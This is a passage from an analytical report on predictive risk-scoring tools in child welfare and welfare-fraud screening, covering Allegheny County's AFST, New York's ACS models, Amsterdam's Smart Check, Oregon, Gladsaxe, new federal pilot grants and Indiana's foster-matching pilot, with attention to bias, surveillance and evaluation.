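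Oregon made the decision a few weeks after the same news agency publicised GroupLens's finding that the AFST alone would have produced a wider racial gap in Allegheny County than staff did. That finding concerned a different model and a hypothetical rule, so it was weak evidence of how Oregon's staff were using Oregon's corrected score. Oregon also had no trial showing that the manual system would be fairer. A manual form still depends on caseworkers' answers, and outsiders may find it harder to check for bias than a model with fixed weights.

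California had more direct evidence when it abandoned its plan for a state tool, which it had piloted for three years starting in 2016. A state report obtained by The Imprint, a child welfare news outlet, concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025).

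### Families nobody had reported

The plans in New Zealand and Gladsaxe were much harder to defend than hotline scores because they concerned families who had not come to the attention of child protection. A hotline score affects a family only after somebody has called the hotline.

Vaithianathan's team had built a model for New Zealand's government before it worked on the AFST. Officials then proposed to score about 60,000 newborns and wait two years to see which predictions came true. Anne Tolley, the minister for social development, stopped the study in 2015 and wrote on the briefing that children were not "lab rats". She objected to officials identifying children in danger and then just watching. But leaving predictions unused is one of the few ways to learn how accurate they are when nobody intervenes. Researchers can avoid part of this conflict by scoring old records, as they do when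 they first test most of these models.

Gladsaxe, a suburb of Copenhagen, wanted to combine municipal records to spot vulnerable children early. Its model assigned 3,000 points for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. The plan needed a change in the law, and Denmark's government wanted to let other municipalities combine records too. Politicians, academics and the press objected to the surveillance of ordinary families. In December 2018, a thief took a municipal computer holding data on about 20,000 residents. The government shelved the legislation, and the municipality never used the model on its families.

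Neither project failed because of a poor AUC. A more accurate model would still have scored families who had not asked for anything or been accused of wrongdoing.

### Amsterdam's fairness-tested model

Amsterdam took more care than most cities in designing Smart Check, which scored applications for welfare benefits and sent the riskiest to an investigator. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender and nationality. The city paid for outside reviews and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

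In early tests the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which greatly reduced the difference. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed an investigation. The city ended the project that November.

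Amsterdam had fitted the correction to past investigations, and new applicants differed from the people in them. Rotterdam could have had similar problems with its fraud model for years without knowing. Amsterdam discovered its problems within months because it ran a pilot with criteria for success and was willing to stop. Of the withdrawals covered here, Amsterdam's is the best supported by evidence.

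### Allegheny County and its critics

Allegheny County has kept the AFST for ten years despite more criticism than any other tool of its kind. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known case against it in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argued that the county's database is full of poor families because they use public clinics, drug treatment and benefits, while a wealthy family that pays for a private therapist and a nanny hardly appears in it. The model therefore risks treating signs of poverty as signs of bad parenting, and each new contact with the county adds to a family's file.

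The Associated Press publicised the GroupLens study in 2022 and reported in 2023 that the Justice Department was examining the tool for possible civil rights violations. Disabled parents were a particular concern because the model has used mental health care records.

Erin Dalton, who directed the county's human services department, defended the tool to the Associated Press, saying caseworkers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county can also cite the hospital data on injuries and its own findings of narrower racial gaps in screening. Critics who want to abolish the score still have to explain why screeners using the same database without it would treat poor families better.

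Version 2 dropped benefit records and the re-referral model, which met some of the objections. The tool still used other public-service records, so Eubanks's argument still applied.

The county's reply does not address the strongest part of her argument. The hospital comparison does not show that a low score is reliable for a family with private insurance and no public records. If the database misses such families, the AFST will underestimate the risk to their children, and removing a few predictors linked to poverty would not supply the missing records.

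### New York City's model

New York's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses its score at a later stage. ACS built its models with consultants from two local universities after the deaths of two children, according to Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, and launched the first in 2018. About ten days into an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of suffering severe harm, and the highest estimate becomes the case's score. The city opens about 50,000 investigations a year, and a quality assurance unit can review about 3,000. The unit picks the cases with the highest scores, according to New York City's *LL35* (2024), an annual list of algorithms required by local law.

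A senior specialist may then meet with the investigators and tell them to take steps they might have skipped, such as interviewing relatives, consulting a clinician or talking to the agency's lawyers. The model does not determine whether a case is investigated or a child is removed.

The Markup obtained ACS's internal audit and found that the model uses 279 variables, including past injuries, the number and length of calls about a child, the mother's age, the number of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the family's neighbourhood. According to the audit, the cases of severe harm in the training data are from 2013 and 2014. Just Tech gives a range of 2009 to 2017 for two ACS models, so the two accounts may describe different versions.

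ACS's auditors acknowledged that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" and that location could partly stand in for race. In New York, callers report Black families at seven times the rate of white families. The auditors also wrote that any prediction of severe harm was more likely to be wrong than right, because such harm is rare. Illinois dropped its tool over a similar weakness. New York, however, fixes the number of reviews at 3,000, so a false alarm takes up a review but does not create an extra case.

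The agency's best argument for the model is that somebody has to choose those 3,000. Before the model, ACS used simple criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who had used drugs or alcohol. The auditors found that the model was better at identifying past cases that had ended in harm. The earlier criteria also judged families by category, apparently less accurately.

Critics object mostly to the secrecy and to the consequences of a flag. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers that the model has flagged a case. Keeping the flag from caseworkers may prevent bias, but that reason does not apply to a parent's lawyer once the case is in court. The digital rights group EFF argued in June 2025 that the tool can put families under closer scrutiny without proper justification or oversight. ACS told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias, that it audits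 the model's performance by race and ethnicity, and that staff make every decision about a family.

ACS has not studied whether the extra reviews change what happens to families, and a spokesperson said that an experiment to test this was not feasible. But comparing cases near the cut-off would be a fairly good substitute. Cases ranked just inside the top 3,000 should be nearly the same as those just outside, except that only the cases inside get a specialist review. ACS could compare later removals, repeat reports and injuries in the two groups without denying anyone a review, though severe harm would be too rare to compare this way.

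### The dispute in 2026

Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) widened the argument in August. By then, New York City's *LL35* (2026) listed 86 tools, including six ACS algorithms. One forecasts each area's weekly caseload for the next 12 months. Another predicts which families are most likely to become homeless, so that ACS can give them priority for its 100 housing vouchers.

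Defector reporter Sohini Desai argues that such tools make rationing look like mathematics and draw attention away from the shortage. ACS's director of predictive analytics, Shruti Pandey, describes the algorithms as a way to "flag high-risk cases for support". Defector also interviewed a mother who had accepted preventive services after domestic violence, partly hoping to get nappies and other basics. She instead got frequent unannounced visits to her home and to her daughter's school and doctor.

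Her account does not mention a score, so it is not evidence about the model's accuracy. It does show why ACS and its critics fail to address each other's arguments. ACS counts a review or a service as help, but many parents experience it as a threat. If the parents are right, a better model would only change which families are threatened. The voucher tool is easier to defend because a voucher is plainly useful to the family that gets one, and even with a thousand vouchers the city would have to choose among families somehow.

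Dalton now runs social services in New York, so her defence of the AFST has become part of the dispute there too. City councillor Jennifer Gutiérrez has proposed outside teams to oversee automated tools. A state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, would require a civil rights audit before an agency uses such a tool, and would give people notice of a decision and a way to contest it.

### What the surviving tools have in common

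Owning the model seems to help a tool survive, mainly because an agency that wants to keep the tool can repair it more easily. Allegheny County owns the AFST and could change the target, the predictors and the defaults when staff or critics objected. New York's agency also owns its model. Illinois bought scores from outside firms, and its new director could end the programme by not going ahead with a contract. However, Oregon and Amsterdam dropped their tools even though they controlled the models.

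Allegheny could answer its critics with an outside evaluation, but New York has used its model for eight years without any study of its effects. Amsterdam abandoned its model because of what careful testing showed. Evaluation should make an agency more likely to drop a bad tool, so it is sometimes a good sign when an agency drops one early.

Narrow use more clearly helped tools last. New York and Los Angeles use scores to choose among investigations that are already open, and Allegheny uses one after somebody has called to report a concern. The plans to score families whom nobody had reported never got beyond a proposal. However, Oregon's tool supported the same decision as Allegheny's and lasted only four years.

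Political support probably explains much of the difference between Oregon and Allegheny. Marc Cherna ran Allegheny's human services department for about 25 years, introduced the AFST and handed over to Dalton, his deputy, in 2021. The people responsible for the tool had also chosen it. In Illinois, the director who ended the programme had inherited it from a predecessor. How the AFST fares now that Dalton has left may show how much it depended on that support.

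These findings come from nine tools that became well known, usually because reporters or researchers wrote about them. The sample therefore misses agencies that quietly let a contract lapse or used an unremarkable tool for years. With so few cases and no random selection, nearly any trait shared by the tools that agencies kept could be a coincidence. Whether an agency kept a tool is also weak evidence of whether the tool helped. An agency may keep a useless tool because it has paid for it, or drop a useful one after bad press.

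### New federal money and its conditions

The federal government is now paying more agencies to try predictive tools. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), notice HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037, offered $6 million for about ten three-year projects, at $400,000 to $600,000 each. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, although most of the American evidence comes from counties. In the agency's *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), its head, Alex Adams, said the aim was to scale up what counties had tested.

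Twenty jurisdictions submitted 21 applications for federal grants to test predictive analytics in child welfare. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the winners as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000, about half of what Allegheny County paid for version 1 of the AFST and its evaluations. States without a grant can still claim back half of certain costs.

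Under the notice, an agency that takes the money has to:

- design, put into use and test a model, and involve families and local groups in its design and oversight
- train staff and set up rules for who controls the data and the model
- monitor the model continuously, including how it will re-examine the weights
- set risk thresholds, check that they suit the area, and allow staff to override them
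- measure results, share them with other agencies, and plan for the end of the federal money

These conditions address several causes of past failures. Illinois might have noticed its strange percentages sooner if it had been required to review its thresholds. But none of the conditions calls for a comparison group, random checks or a record of the score that staff saw. An agency could meet them all, report that removals had fallen, and still not know whether the model contributed to the drop.

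The notice is also unclear about race, the issue over which Oregon and California gave up their tools. It calls for applicants to show experience with equity and "bias mitigation", but forbids them, as far as the law allows, to spend the grant on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including related research. A state that wants to test whether its score is less accurate for Black children would have to work out which clause applies, and a cautious lawyer may advise against using the grant for the test.

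Adams said the funded projects all concern "decision support, not decision making". Polish job advisers were also formally allowed to overrule their tool, but they rarely did.

Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes the most ambitious plan published in any detail. The state will build and maintain its own platform instead of buying one, which should make the models easier to inspect and change. It also wants to cover a lot with $600,000, from early prevention to placement, reunification and permanent homes. One aim is to use data from several sources to find families at higher risk of abuse or neglect "before a crisis occurs". Gladsaxe had much the same aim. Nebraska may avoid the objections raised in Denmark if it limits this to families already in contact with child protection, but searching the records of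 families nobody has reported would probably meet the same objections.

### Indiana's foster-matching pilot

Indiana's pilot, which began on 30 September 2026, concerns a different decision, where to place foster children. The state will develop an algorithm that uses patterns in successful placements to suggest families. Staff and foster parents will see the results on a new screen, and staff will be able to reject any match, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026).

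Harmony Gist, chief of staff at the Indiana Department of Child Services, said that the tool would probably use AI at some point, although rules on confidential information currently limit this. Under the department's staff policy, AI "cannot be used as a decision-making tool" and workers must use their own judgement about placements. A ranked list of families fits that policy only if staff have the time and the alternatives to choose a family lower on the list.

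Nearly 11,500 Indiana children were living outside their homes in October 2026, and the number of foster homes has been falling faster than the number of children. In 2025, 228 children spent more than 23 hours in a state child-services office because staff had nowhere to send them. Matching can make better use of the available homes, but when three children need the same free bed, two of them will have to wait even if the ranking is perfect.

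Family-Match, an earlier tool that paired children with possible adoptive parents, had mixed results. According to the Associated Press' *Does an AI tool help boost adoptions?*, two states dropped it after pilots that produced only a few adoptions. Social workers in Florida, Georgia and Virginia said it often led them to families unwilling to adopt the child. Some Florida agencies were happier with it because it helped them reach more prospective parents.

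Indiana's model will face a version of the selective labels problem, because the records only show how children got on with the families that took them in, not how they would have got on with other families. If staff have usually sent teenagers with difficult histories to a few experienced foster parents, many of those placements will have broken down, and a simple model could give those parents low scores. The developers will need to compare families who took in similar children.

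A faster search for foster families is a more modest and more plausible benefit. The Villages, a non-profit that arranges foster placements for the state, told Focal News that its staff now search for families by hand in a large spreadsheet. A tool that only sped up this search could get some children out of an office sooner, even if its matches were no better than the ones staff make now.
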